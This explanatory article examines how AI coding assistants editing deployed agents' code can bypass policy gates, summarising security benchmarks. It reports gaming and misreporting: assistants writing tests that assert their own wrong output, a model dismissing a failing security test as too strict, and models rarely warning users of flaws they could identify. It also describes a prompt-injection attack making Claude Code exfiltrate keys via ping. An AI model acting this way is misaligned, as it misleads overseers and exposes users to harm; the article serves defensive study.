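# AI coding assistants editing production agent code: how architectural controls get bypassed and what prevents it

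## What can a coding assistant break when it edits a deployed agent?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses what to do next and ordinary software carries out the choice. Shops run agents that answer customers and issue refunds, and software companies run agents that fix bugs. Agents need repairs and new features after deployment, and coding assistants, another kind of AI system, now do much of that work. Some coding assistants only suggest the next line of a file. Others, such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, run commands, install packages, edit files and push the result to a shared repository on their own, according to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice for programmers.

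Two AI systems are involved, and they are easy to confuse because people call both of them "agents". The coding assistant writes and edits source code, including the code that runs the deployed agent. The deployed agent is in service and connected to customers and a bank account. The two usually don't interact. The assistant finishes its task, engineers release the new version, and the deployed agent runs it.

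An edit can break a feature, and then a test fails or a customer complains. A harder problem is an edit that lets the deployed agent do something its owners had ruled out, while every feature still works and every test passes.

### Model, harness and policy gate

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness, the ordinary program around the model, turns that text into action by giving the model tools, checking its requests and carrying them out. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), based on a reading of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness and describes seven parts that every harness has in some form. One is the loop that alternates between asking the model and acting on its answer. Another is the safety and permissions part, which controls what runs, what must wait for a human and what may not run at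 all.

These parts vary greatly in size. The smallest system in the study, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines of Python, and its safety part consists only of limits on cost and steps. OpenAI's Codex has policy rules, a language model that reviews requests for approval, and an operating-system sandbox.

In a simplified example, a customer tells a shop's refund agent that a lamp arrived broken. The harness sends this message to the model, along with a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to call the tool `refund` for order 5512 and $150. This request is only text, so no money has moved yet. The harness then reads the request, looks up the `refund` function and runs it, and the function contacts the payment service.

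The policy gate, the central component that must approve and log every action of the deployed agent before it happens, is somewhere on that route. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) calls the rules that such a gate applies a "permission model": which actions the agent may take automatically, which need approval, and which it may never take. The paper separates these rules from sandboxing, which places technical limits on the process, because either can fail while the other holds. A process can stay within its sandbox and still do something destructive that nobody authorised. For example, the refund agent has to reach the payment service to do its job, so the sandbox must allow the connection, but it cannot distinguish a refund that a manager would approve from one that she would refuse.

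Leaving the decision to the model is risky because it may misread an order, or a customer may talk it into being too generous. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security outside it, much as an operating system does with the programs it runs. On this view, the surrounding software has to stop a forbidden request before it takes effect, whether the request comes from an attacker's manipulation, an error or some goal of the model's own.

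The argument puts a great deal of weight on the harness, and the harness is what a coding assistant edits.

### The bulk refund

Suppose a shop requires its agent to pay refunds only through a policy gate, which logs each refund and holds any above $200 for human review. The gate is a function that each tool has to call, and the harness runs whatever tool the model requests. An engineer asks a coding assistant to "add bulk refunds". The assistant finds the module that connects to the payment company, works out how to call it, and writes a new tool. The listing below shows the gate, the old tool and the new one, and omits every import except the relevant one.

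```python
# policy/gate.py (already in the repository)
def pay_refund(order_id, amount):
    log.record("refund", order_id, amount)
    if amount > 200:
        return hold_for_human(order_id, amount)
    return client.refund(order_id, amount)

# tools/refund.py (already in the repository)
def refund(order_id, amount):
    return gate.pay_refund(order_id, amount)

# tools/bulk_refund.py (written by the coding assistant)
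from payments import client

def bulk_refund(refunds):
    return [client.refund(order_id, amount) for order_id, amount in refunds]
```

The new function is tidy and does what the engineer asked. The assistant also writes a test that replaces the payment client with a mock, requests refunds of $150, $180 and $900, and checks that the mock received three payments. This test passes, and so do the older ones, including those for the gate, because the assistant has not changed the gate's code.

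Then the deployed agent uses `bulk_refund` on three real orders for the same amounts. If it had sent them through `refund` one at a time, the gate would have written three log entries, paid two refunds worth $330 in total, and held the third, worth $900, for a human. Instead, `bulk_refund` pays all three, $1,230 in total, and writes nothing to the log. The missing entries may matter as much as the $900, because the shop's staff would check the log for a refund that should not have gone out.

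What the edit has broken is a security invariant: a statement about security that must hold on every path through the program. In this case the statement is "no refund goes out without approval by the policy gate". The route from `bulk_refund` straight to the payment client is a bypass, meaning a path through the code that reaches a sensitive operation without passing the safeguard that should guard it. (A safeguard is any existing code in the repository that enforces a security rule. The gate is one.)

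The assistant's test for the bulk refund asserts the wrong behaviour. It passes only if the stand-in receives three payments, so it would have failed if the assistant had routed the refunds through the gate, because the stand-in would then have received two. OWASP warns that a passing test suite gives no independent assurance if the same agent wrote both the tests and the code, and advises reviewers to look for tests that assert the behaviour the agent produced instead of the correct behaviour.

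### A rule without a file

The shop's rule that all refunds must pass the gate isn't written in any of the three files involved. `gate.py` contains the $200 limit, `refund.py` calls the gate, and the payment client does neither and pays out on any call. Before the edit, all refunds passed the gate only because no other tool called the client. A coding assistant or a newly hired programmer could read all three files closely without learning that a fourth file calling the client would be a mistake.

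Jet Anderson (2026) argues in *The Agentic SDLC*, a software security paper published by the insurer GEICO, that engineers know about system boundaries, trust assumptions and data flows that never appear in the code they commit. A coding agent lacks this context unless somebody writes it down, so it can produce working code that violates an assumption the architect thought too obvious to document. Anderson writes as a practitioner and gives no measurements to support the argument.

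Invariants are also hard to test. A feature test checks the result of one path through the program, but an invariant must hold on every path, including those nobody has written yet. A test suite that covers every route to the payment client becomes incomplete when someone adds a tool that reaches it by a new route.

### What the 1970s had to say about it

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer safely, and a panel of experts studied how to do it. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), the panel's report, recommends building such systems around a reference monitor, a component that checks every reference by any program to any other program, file or device against a list of what the program's user may do. The policy gate is a reference monitor for an agent's actions.

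The report sets three requirements for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because a check that others can alter protects nothing. It must always be invoked. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can establish that it works correctly and that programs never skip it.

The report adds to "always invoked" that if a system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and completely tested. By writing three lines of code, the assistant has made `bulk_refund.py` part of that apparatus, alongside the gate. Nobody at the shop decided this or has examined the file as security code.

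James Anderson gives the example of a machine of the time, the HIS 635, running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write data, a program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the hardware check switched off, so the system did not always invoke its own monitor. The supervisor could not itself serve as the monitor because, with its supporting software, it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely. For the same reason, a modern agent's whole harness cannot be treated as the policy gate, with nothing inside it counting as a bypass. The largest harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied are on the order of a million lines long.

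The Air Force panel worried about a hostile user, whereas the shop's edit was well meant. That doesn't necessarily make the shop's problem easier. The panel's report says the controls of the day existed only to contain accidents and errors, but those were accidents by people who used the system. The bulk refund is an accident by one of the system's authors, and it changes which controls apply.

Security engineers use the term *complete mediation* for the requirement that a system check every access to a protected operation. The principle covers start-up, crash recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, so a nightly job that retries failed refunds needs the gate as much as the agent's main loop does. It also calls for caution about remembering earlier approvals to save time, since the program has to discard them when the rules change.

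*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the principle to AI agents. An agent's monitor may consist of several pieces, such as a gateway in front of the tools and a filter on outgoing network traffic, as long as together they check every security-relevant action before it happens and nothing can bypass them. The paper lists a developer accidentally introducing a bug into the monitor as one way to violate complete mediation. The bulk refund is a similar case, except that the shop's monitor has no bug, so someone inspecting only `gate.py` would find nothing wrong.

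A companion principle, *fail-safe defaults*, is that a system should refuse an action when a check is missing or cannot finish. A system that does this *fails closed*, while one that allows the action *fails open*. Suppose the gate's log server goes down. If the gate fails closed, it stops paying refunds, customers complain, and an engineer repairs the server. If it fails open, it keeps paying refunds, and quite possibly nobody notices the outage for weeks. The classical advice is therefore to refuse by default and list the conditions under which access is allowed, so that a mistake in the list tends to show up as a refusal.

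The shop's software as a whole fails open because the payment client pays any caller that leaves the gate out, even though the gate itself may well fail closed when its log server is down. If the client had refused any call without the gate's approval, omitting the gate would have caused an error instead of a payment the first time anyone ran the tool against the real client.

### Two failures that look similar

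People sometimes discuss the faulty edit together with two other problems, and the remedies for those would not have helped the shop.

A coding assistant can do damage directly, using access it was given. OWASP notes that many developers turn on automatic approval, which lets the assistant work with their full permissions and little oversight. An assistant with production credentials might delete a live database while cleaning up. Narrower credentials or a sandbox would limit this kind of harm, which happens during the assistant's own session. The assistant that wrote `bulk_refund`, however, needed only permission to edit text files, not access to the payment service, and could have written the tool inside the strictest sandbox. The harm came later, when the deployed agent used credentials it was supposed to have.

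An attacker can also hijack an assistant through indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the assistant reads, such as a bug report or a web page. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which a malicious instruction in a code file directed Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out with `ping`, a network command that the product allowed without asking the user. Sensible precautions against such attacks are to treat repository content as untrusted and to restrict what the assistant can send out. In the shop, by contrast, the engineer made an honest request, the repository contained nothing hostile, and the assistant carried out the request as worded.

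The problems do overlap, because anyone who finds an unintended bypass can use it. Before `bulk_refund` was added, if a fraudster convinced the refund agent that a dozen expensive orders never arrived, the gate would have sent the claims to a human. Now the only safeguard left is the model's judgement, which the gate was meant to avoid relying on.

### How much agent code do assistants write?

In 2026 GitHub used its coding assistant, Copilot, to move Copilot's own runtime from the programming language TypeScript to Rust. The runtime is the software that runs Copilot as an agent, in effect its harness. Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), the company's own account, describes an unusual case in which the coding assistant and the deployed agent were the same product. Such cases are becoming less unusual. Gertler and colleagues observe that the leading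 coding agents now generate portions of their own harness code and configuration.

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of production Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, Toub, drove most of the work, with a team behind him. AI model usage cost about $120,000, and Toub spent about three weeks of his own time. He estimates that before agents the job would have taken a whole team a year or two. The team replaced one component at a time in the main branch and shipped 135 releases during the rewrite, so the agent stayed in service throughout. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) counts 128 pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review before they join the main code) and mentions automated testing and human review. If those pull requests contained all of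 the new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each.

Other teams submit far more changes than that. Microsoft's *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026) reports that nine engineers working on a different agent merged 1,211 pull requests on October 21, or about 135 per engineer. AI agents wrote most of the code. Automated checks and agent reviewers examined every change. The engineers had set the security boundaries and reviewed only the riskier changes themselves.

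Engineer's Codex mentions no safeguard that went missing in GitHub's move. A rewrite has an advantage over a new feature because the old program serves as a specification, but the newsletter cautions that agents miss the old system's hidden behaviour. The shop's rule about refunds would be an example. Running the old program and comparing outputs could not reveal the rule, because no path in the old program broke it.

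## Why does code that works leave out the system's safeguards?

The shop's coding assistant may have written `bulk_refund` without ever opening `gate.py`, or it may have copied an old script that called the payment client directly. It may also have read the gate and still written a tool that doesn't call it, or that calls it only after sending the money. The finished code might look much the same in each case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Showing the assistant the gate helps if it never opened the file but does little if it had already read it.

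Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, measured all four of these causes, using real programs with known vulnerabilities.

### Measuring a missing safeguard

CASE-BENCH is a collection of 145 coding tasks based on 144 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. Each task gives a model the last version of a program before the fix, with the vulnerable code (typically about ten lines) removed, and a description of what the missing code should do. The model then has to write that code. The description doesn't mention any attack or defence, and the model isn't told that the task involves security. An assistant asked to "add bulk refunds" is in much the same position.

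The researchers then build the program, run functional tests on it and attack it with a working exploit for the original vulnerability. The program may fail to build, or it may build but fail a functional test. If it passes every test but the exploit still works, the paper calls it "correct but exploitable". The bulk refund would have been in this category. Code counts as secure only if it passes the tests and withstands the exploit.

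Both functional tests and exploits are necessary, because code that refuses every request would withstand any exploit. The researchers confirmed that such code fails the functional tests for all 145 tasks. "Secure" here means only that the code withstood the one exploit supplied with its task. When the researchers wrote variants of the exploit for 40 tasks, 7.3% of the code that had withstood the original failed against a variant.

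Six models attempted every task three times. When they saw only the file with the hole in it, 56.9% of their attempts passed the functional tests, and 12.6% both passed and were secure. The 44.3% that passed but were exploitable made up more than three quarters of the working code. The tasks cover places where human programmers had already made a mistake, so the figures don't indicate how often assistants leave out safeguards in ordinary development.

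Exploits take a lot of effort to write. An easier method is static analysis, in which a tool searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it. Yu and colleagues applied both methods to 28,984 pieces of working code, and the results differed for 36.8% of them. Static analysis missed 40% of the code that the exploit broke, including code with off-by-one checks. It also flagged 27% of the code that withstood the exploit, although some of that code may have been vulnerable to an attack that the exploit didn't try. The choice of method also changed which techniques for helping the models looked best, because static analysis favored code that merely contained defensive patterns. The study used a single set of static queries, and a better set might be more accurate.

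The researchers sorted 21,945 pieces of correct but exploitable code by what had gone wrong. In 44% of cases, the model had not seen a sufficient safeguard. In 19%, the code resembled insecure code the model had seen. In 16%, the model had seen a safeguard but left it out, and in 10%, it called the safeguard but the attack still worked. In 13%, the code lacked only a general precaution that doesn't depend on the project. The categories overlap. The sorting was automatic, and a manual check found it most reliable for safeguards the model hadn't seen and least reliable for imitation of insecure code.

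### The assistant never sees the safeguard

In 99 of the 145 tasks, a programmer could not work out the security requirement from the description and the file alone, and had to find it elsewhere in the repository.

Coding assistants often miss the relevant safeguard even when they can search for it. Yu and colleagues tested three assistants: Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the research tool SWE-agent running either Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Three attempts at each task gave 1,305 runs. The assistants could search the whole repository and run the program, but could edit only the missing region. They read an average of 127,000 to 204,000 tokens per run (a token is a word or part of one), yet came across the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs, depending on the assistant.

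The searches help explain this. About 71% named something functional, such as a file format, while 9% named a security concept. Only 13% had a security purpose, however they were worded. Yu and colleagues argue that a request describes what the code should do, so an assistant searches for code that does similar things. But safeguards are often in a central module that looks nothing like the code being written.

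The shop is a fairly easy case because `gate.py` calls the payment client, so a search for `client.refund` would find it. The same search would miss the shop's rules if they were in a general permissions module that had no reference to refunds.

When an assistant both saw the safeguard and used it, 34.5% of its results were secure, compared with 12.7% when it never saw the safeguard. This comparison is observational, so the assistants may simply have found safeguards more often on easier tasks. A separate experiment gives better evidence of cause. The researchers gave models exactly the safeguards each task needed, along with the code on the attack path, and then removed one item. Removing a safe library function lowered the secure rate by 8.1 percentage points. Removing the rule that defines what is allowed lowered it by 5.2 points overall and by 11.3 points on access control tasks. Replacing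 the removed item with irrelevant code of the same length made little difference, so the drops came from losing the content rather than from having less text.

Access control, which governs who may do what, is the part of the benchmark closest to a policy gate. When models were given only the target file, they produced secure code in 2.0% of attempts on the 25 access-control tasks. Supplying the relevant safeguards raised the rate to 17.6%, but most attempts still didn't produce secure code.

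Models also seem to recognise a safeguard partly by a name such as `check_permission`. When the researchers gave a safeguard a neutral name throughout the repository, the secure rate fell by 3.1 points, and by 4.6 points on web tasks. By this measure, the shop's `pay_refund` is a poor name because nothing in it suggests a check.

### It copies nearby code that lacks one

A repository can also contain unsafe examples. In 74 of the CASE-BENCH tasks, other code in the project handled the same kind of untrusted input without a guard. Adding one such example to the model's context raised the share of correct but exploitable code by 6.3 percentage points, even though the proper safeguard was still there. Adding irrelevant code of the same length raised it by 0.6 points.

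*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tests this effect with 20 pairs of tasks built from five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. Both tasks in a pair require the same missing code in the same place. They differ only in similar code elsewhere in the repository, which mostly contains the necessary check in one version and mostly lacks it in the other.

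One pair comes from OpenSC, a smart card library. The assistant has to complete a function that builds a file path, and a neighbouring file contains a function with similar logic. Only the secure version of that function checks that the path will fit into the memory set aside for it. In the two runs that the paper prints, the assistant, running GPT-5.6 Sol, read the neighbouring file both times and included the check only in the run where that function had it.

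All five models in the study wrote secure code less often when the surrounding code was insecure. The secure rate was 25 to 49 percentage points lower, and 35.4 points lower on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, with 91% of its attempts secure when the surrounding code was secure and 42% when it was insecure. Twenty pairs is a small sample, and the functional check tested only whether the program built. But everything else stayed fixed, so it is hard to attribute gaps of this size to anything except the surrounding code.

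The effect was much weaker in a second experiment, in which assistants wrote 96 new web applications next to existing, unrelated ones. Compared with an empty repository, having insecure applications nearby lowered the rate of correct and secure results by 3.4 points on average, and having secure ones nearby raised it by 4.4. The researchers suggest that copying is stronger when the assistant has to read existing code to do its job. Adding a tool to a deployed agent probably requires this, since the assistant must learn from the existing tools how to register a new one and call outside services.

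The assistants could often identify the flaws in their code when asked, but they rarely warned the user unprompted. Three of the models, asked to review their own vulnerable code for bugs, found the exact flaw 69.9% of the time. When the researchers used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the models why they had written the code that way, the models cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user of the flaw at the end of 11.8% of its vulnerable attempts and Claude Opus 5 at the end of 5.9%, while the other three models never did.

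Telling the assistants to follow the repository's style widened the gap between good and bad surrounding code to 39–55 points. Warning them against copying bugs, or giving them a general reminder about security, narrowed it to 11–32 points. In the web applications, the warning also reduced the benefit of good examples, which suggests that the assistants copied less of everything rather than copying more selectively.

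Sun and colleagues worry that copied flaws will accumulate, because each one becomes another example for the next assistant. They measured only a single step, so it is unknown how quickly this would happen in practice. The shop shows how it could start. Its agent used to have one refund tool, which called the gate. It now has a second that doesn't, and an assistant looking for an example to follow may pick either.

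### It sees the safeguard and leaves it out

In the 1,305 runs, assistants that saw the relevant safeguard failed to use it 41% of the time. Only 15.8% of those runs ended in secure code, barely more than when the assistant never saw the safeguard.

The same problem appears when a tool selects the context for the model. Yu and colleagues compared methods that look for functionally useful code with two that look for security information. With the security methods, cases where the model lacked a safeguard fell from 20.6 to 12.3 per 100 attempts, but cases where it ignored or misapplied one rose from 10.7 to 21.3. The secure rate rose by about four to six points compared with providing the target file alone, but much of the potential gain was lost because the models didn't properly use the information they had.

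The amount of text may be part of the reason. A safeguard in the middle of a 4,000-token context did 0.6 points worse than one in a better position, and in a 64,000-token context the gap was 5.9 points. But an assistant can also leave out a defence it has just written down. Express Computer's *AI writes working code 90% of the time* covers a study by the independent researcher Ilya Kabanov, commissioned by the security company Checkmarx. In several of the cases he audited, a model named the right defence in its planning notes and then delivered code without it.

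In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), security experts read 120 failed attempts by six newer models and found related habits. GLM-5.3 sometimes wrote checks but never called them. When Kimi-K3's own tests revealed a security problem, it argued that the test was too strict and continued without fixing the problem.

A plausible reason is that assistants stop once the feature works. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared secure and insecure attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, all of which worked. In the secure ones, the model had more often planned for the particular danger, written a defence against it and tested that defence. Writing the defence correlated most strongly with a secure result (0.47), followed by planning (0.29) and testing (0.20). A weaker model, Qwen 3.5 35B, was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for dangers that the request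 didn't mention.

### It checks in the wrong place

Yu and colleagues look most closely at a case from OpenEMR, a program for managing medical records. Until developers fixed the problem in 2022, any logged-in user could amend a patient's record through a page named `add_edit_amendments.php`. The fix is a short check at the top of the page. If the user lacks the `amendment` permission for patient records, the program shows an error page and stops.

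A model filling this hole has to find out which permission to require. The task description doesn't include it, and the only other place it appears is `demographics.php`, in code that controls part of the patient's summary page. Much of the nearer code is misleading. Further down in the target file, the program checks a different permission, `trans`, to decide how to display the form. The related pages for listing and printing amendments don't check any permission.

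Each of the six models made three attempts under each condition, which gives 18 attempts per row.

| What the model saw besides the target file | Secure attempts out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Code chosen for its functional relevance | 3 at most |
| General security advice from outside the project | 1 |
| Code on the path from the form to the database, with its checks | 6 |
| The correct safeguard and the full path of the attack | 12 |

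Giving the models code chosen for relevance failed mainly because the unguarded sister pages look most like the page in question, and the models imitated them. Claude Code's selection included `demographics.php` but ranked it behind the sister pages. The general advice led models to add the wrong check. Some attempts only required the user to be logged in, which the attacker was. Others required administrator rights, which would have locked out the clinicians who are supposed to make amendments. The fourth method did better because it traced the request from the form that sends it to the database write and collected the checks along the way.

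Even when given the right information, the models failed in six of 18 attempts. In four of those, they called the correct permission check only after the page had processed the request. An unauthorised user would presumably see an error message, but the patient's record would already have changed.

In the shop, the equivalent would be a `bulk_refund` that pays first and then reports each payment to a logging and approval function. Someone who searched the file for a call to the gate would find one, but it would run too late to stop the payment. A safeguard can also be in the right place but cover too little. Some CASE-BENCH vulnerabilities needed fixes in several files. In those tasks, 14% of the correct but exploitable attempts guarded the new code properly but used an unchecked value from another file.

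### More context

If assistants miss safeguards because they don't see them, an obvious remedy is to show them more of the repository. Yu and colleagues tried this by giving the models as much of each project as would fit in 128,000 tokens, a limit that also had to cover the prompt and the answer.

| What the model saw besides the target file | Average tokens added | Passed functional tests | Secure |
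|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 56.9% | 12.6% |
| As much of the repository as fits | 118,000 | 60.9% | 12.1% |
| Code that Claude Code selected | 7,200 | 63.8% | 16.3% |
| Code on the path from untrusted input to the sensitive operation, with its checks | 4,100 | 61.2% | 18.1% |
| The known safeguards and the full path of the attack | 2,700 | 62.3% | 24.8% |

The extra text made the code work more often but did not make it more secure. This finding is limited because only 6% of the projects fit into 128,000 tokens. The median project has 1.1 million, so the models saw only about a tenth of a typical repository. But a larger context window may not solve the problem. For one retrieval method, the secure rate rose from 13.5% with no added context to 16.6% with 8,000 tokens, then fell to 14.6% with 32,000. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the share of contexts containing an insecure example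 rose from 41% to 90%, because the additional code included bad examples along with good ones.

Letting the assistant explore the code on its own didn't improve security much either. The three assistants read 16 to 26 times as much code as the retrieval methods supplied. Their rate of working code was 2.7 to 7.1 points higher than that of the best retrieval method using the same model, but their secure rates ranged from 1.3 points lower to 0.5 points higher.

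In the last row of the table, 2,700 tokens of selected context gave better results than 118,000 unselected tokens. Experts who knew the vulnerability selected that context by hand, so it wouldn't be available in practice. The method in the row above needs no such knowledge, and it was the only one of the 13 selection methods with a statistically significant improvement over the target file alone. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 5.6 points or more, so some of the other methods may have helped a little. Even with the context selected by experts, 37.5% of attempts were correct but exploitable.

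### Stronger models

The assistants in *A.S.E 2.0* ran on Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released considerably stronger models, which are clearly more secure on some measures.

The security company Endor Labs tests coding assistants on tasks taken from past security fixes and publishes the scores in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 produced working code for 63.1% of tasks and secure code for 21.8%. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Codex with GPT-6 Astra produced working code for 82.1% and secure code for 34.1%, and that Claude Code with Fable 5.1 reached 87.2% and 36.9%. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, which introduced a similar set of tasks, found that Claude 4 Sonnet produced secure code only 11.8% of the time.

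Among the patches that worked, the share that were also secure rose from about 35% with GPT-5.4 to about 42% with GPT-6 Astra. But because Astra completes many more tasks, the share of all tasks that ended in working but vulnerable code also rose, from about 41% to 48%. A team that merges whatever passes its tests would therefore get more vulnerable code from Astra. Endor Labs also tells the assistants to follow good security practice, and many users don't give that instruction.

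Models produce secure code less often when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 vulnerabilities, with descriptions that never mention security. Five of the six models they tested produced working code about 90% of the time. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced secure code for 25.1% of tasks. When they added one sentence asking for secure code, the rate rose by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points for three of the four models they retested, and by about one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

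The models did best on memory safety (34.3% secure across all six models), where the defence is usually a check on the values the code is handling. They scored 18.3% on access control and 0.7% on tasks where the program must withhold certain information from its users. Wu and colleagues explain that good programmers routinely include a bounds check, whereas a rule about who may see which data depends on decisions that the code doesn't contain. Scores for preventing information leaks remained near the bottom even with the added sentence.

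A smaller test supports the same conclusion. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026) describes how the security company Theori built 28 applications with five models from Anthropic and OpenAI and searched them for flaws. Textbook attacks rarely worked. Flaws that let a user reach other people's data made up 11% of the findings in the small applications and 28% in a large content management system, where the same rule had to hold across hundreds of endpoints. The 28% figure comes from only one large application, and the models had rewritten it from an older program, which may also have affected the result.

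Newer models still copy bad examples. The assistants that did so in the study by Sun and colleagues included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In Kabanov's tests, asking a model to reason more left security unchanged and halved the number of working solutions. Asking it to map out possible threats before writing any code did help, raising the share of secure, working solutions from between 24% and 36% to between 43% and 49%. A separate security review afterwards brought it to between 47% and 56%.

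Some of these results might have been better if the assistants had had more freedom. Yu and colleagues let them edit only the missing region, so they couldn't reorganise the surrounding code or fix nearby code that lacked safeguards. Wu and colleagues asked models to fill in a function, write a whole file or rebuild a large part of a project. Every model's code was at least as secure when it rebuilt part of a project as when it filled in a function, possibly because a model filling a gap in existing code is more likely to reproduce what was there before. The shop's assistant also had more freedom, because it was writing a new file.

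None of these studies tested assistants on deployed agents, so nobody has measured how often an assistant would skip a policy gate. The access-control tasks are the nearest substitute. In OpenEMR, as in the shop, one central mechanism decides who may do what, and each page's code has to call it explicitly.

Future models may well be better at this, because developers can train for it. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 35B on tasks that required it to plan for unstated security needs, write tests for them, and write secure code. On a benchmark of tasks in existing repositories, the secure rate rose by 11.5 points for kinds of weakness that the training had not covered. Training only on examples of secure solutions was less reliable, and mostly taught the model to complete more tasks. An assistant can learn in training to look for a safeguard before it touches something sensitive, but it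 can't learn the shop's refund rule that way, because the rule is specific to one company and was never written down.

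## How often does this happen, and does review catch it?

The failure rates in *A.S.E 2.0* don't carry over to everyday work, but two other kinds of evidence are closer to it. Some researchers have had assistants build whole applications and counted the flaws. Others have examined how human reviewers handled pull requests that assistants submitted to public projects.

### Whole applications

In March 2026 DryRun Security, a company that sells automated code review, published a test of three coding assistants: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports that each assistant built two applications from realistic product specifications, with no security guidance in the prompts. One was a web app for tracking children's allergies and family contacts, and the other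 was a browser racing game with high scores and multiplayer. The assistants added features through pull requests. DryRun's tools scanned each one as it arrived, and scanned each whole codebase before the first feature and after the last.

DryRun counted 143 security issues across 30 pull requests, 26 of which contained at least one. The total is hard to interpret because the final scans of the six codebases list only 53 issues. DryRun may have counted some issues more than once, or the assistants may have fixed many of them before the final scans. Some of the 53 may also date from the web app's starting code, which already had nine.

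Two of the findings are about architecture, and they resemble the bulk refund more closely than the rest. In the first, all three assistants correctly built a login check for the game's ordinary web requests, but the finished games had no login check on their WebSocket connections, which stay open so that the browser and the server can both send messages at any time. A WebSocket connection begins as a request to "upgrade" an ordinary one, and servers often pass that request to a separate handler, which the login check doesn't cover unless somebody connects it.

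The second finding is that every codebase contained a rate limiter, but no assistant had connected it to the application. A rate limiter caps how many requests a user can make in a given time, which stops an attacker from trying thousands of passwords.

The shop's assistant may never have seen the policy gate. That explains the missing login check less well, because each assistant had built the check in the same repository, although an assistant that starts every task in a fresh session has to rediscover its own earlier code. Feature tests wouldn't have revealed the missing login check or the disconnected rate limiter, because a logged-in player can still use the WebSocket connection and a disconnected rate limiter doesn't block any requests.

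The most widespread problem was broken access control, which appeared in both applications from all three assistants. Most cases were endpoints (addresses where a server accepts requests) that let anyone carry out destructive or sensitive operations without logging in. Claude created one in its first pull request for the game, and it was still in the finished game. Most of the severe issues in the finished games came from design choices in the third pull request, which added player accounts and saved games.

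DryRun has a commercial interest in these results and used its own products to produce the counts, including DeepScan, a whole-codebase scanner it had launched the month before (DryRun Security, 2026). TechIntelPro's *DryRun Security Research* (2026), which reports the company's findings, gives the same totals. Neither account mentions human programmers building the same applications, so we can't tell from this test whether people would have done better. The models tested are also several releases old.

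Academic work on older models broadly supports DryRun's findings, though not its exact numbers. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write the server side of web applications. About half of the working programs were exploitable.

### Code that doesn't fit its surroundings

The bulk refund is one of a broader class of errors in which new code is fine by itself but doesn't fit the repository around it. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) calls these structural failures. Its examples include a new web application route without the login guard that all the neighbouring routes have, and code that reads a setting nobody has defined.

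The researchers gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, 60 tasks from ten open-source projects. They ran specialised detectors on the 336 results and found 67 structural failures. Type checkers, which look for mismatched kinds of data, caught two of these failures, while test suites and security scanners caught none.

The 97% miss rate can't be generalized to all faults, because the researchers built several of their detectors for problems that existing tools don't cover. Many of the failures would break a feature rather than open a security hole. For example, 12 involved a missing setting that would crash the program.

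The failure rate varied widely by type of task. Tasks that cut across several layers of a program, such as its configuration and its routes, produced about 45 failures per 100 attempts, compared with 16 for tasks in a single file and 13 for simpler tasks in several files. A policy gate also cuts across a program, since every tool is supposed to use it.

The detector for missing guards found nothing in the 336 results or in 43 public repositories of AI-generated code, where the other detectors found 1,152 problems. This offers limited reassurance because the detector is narrow. It groups related routes and raises an alarm when at least 90% of a group share a guard and a route that changes data lacks it. A group therefore needs at least ten routes before a single missing guard can trigger the alarm. Mothukuri and Parizi add that most of the public projects applied their login check to the whole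 application at once, so no single route could differ from the rest. The shop wouldn't trigger the alarm either, because only one of its two refund tools calls the gate.

AI tools also get permission checks wrong when the task is explicitly about security. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) analyses about 320 AI-written patches for vulnerabilities in Java programs. About 10% passed every functional test but left the program exploitable. Among patches for permission flaws, the figure was 35%.

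### What reviewers merge

All of these results describe code before a human reviewer has accepted or rejected it. Researchers have studied the effect of review using AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five assistants: Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Its curated subset contains 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 GitHub projects, most of them from the first seven months of 2025.

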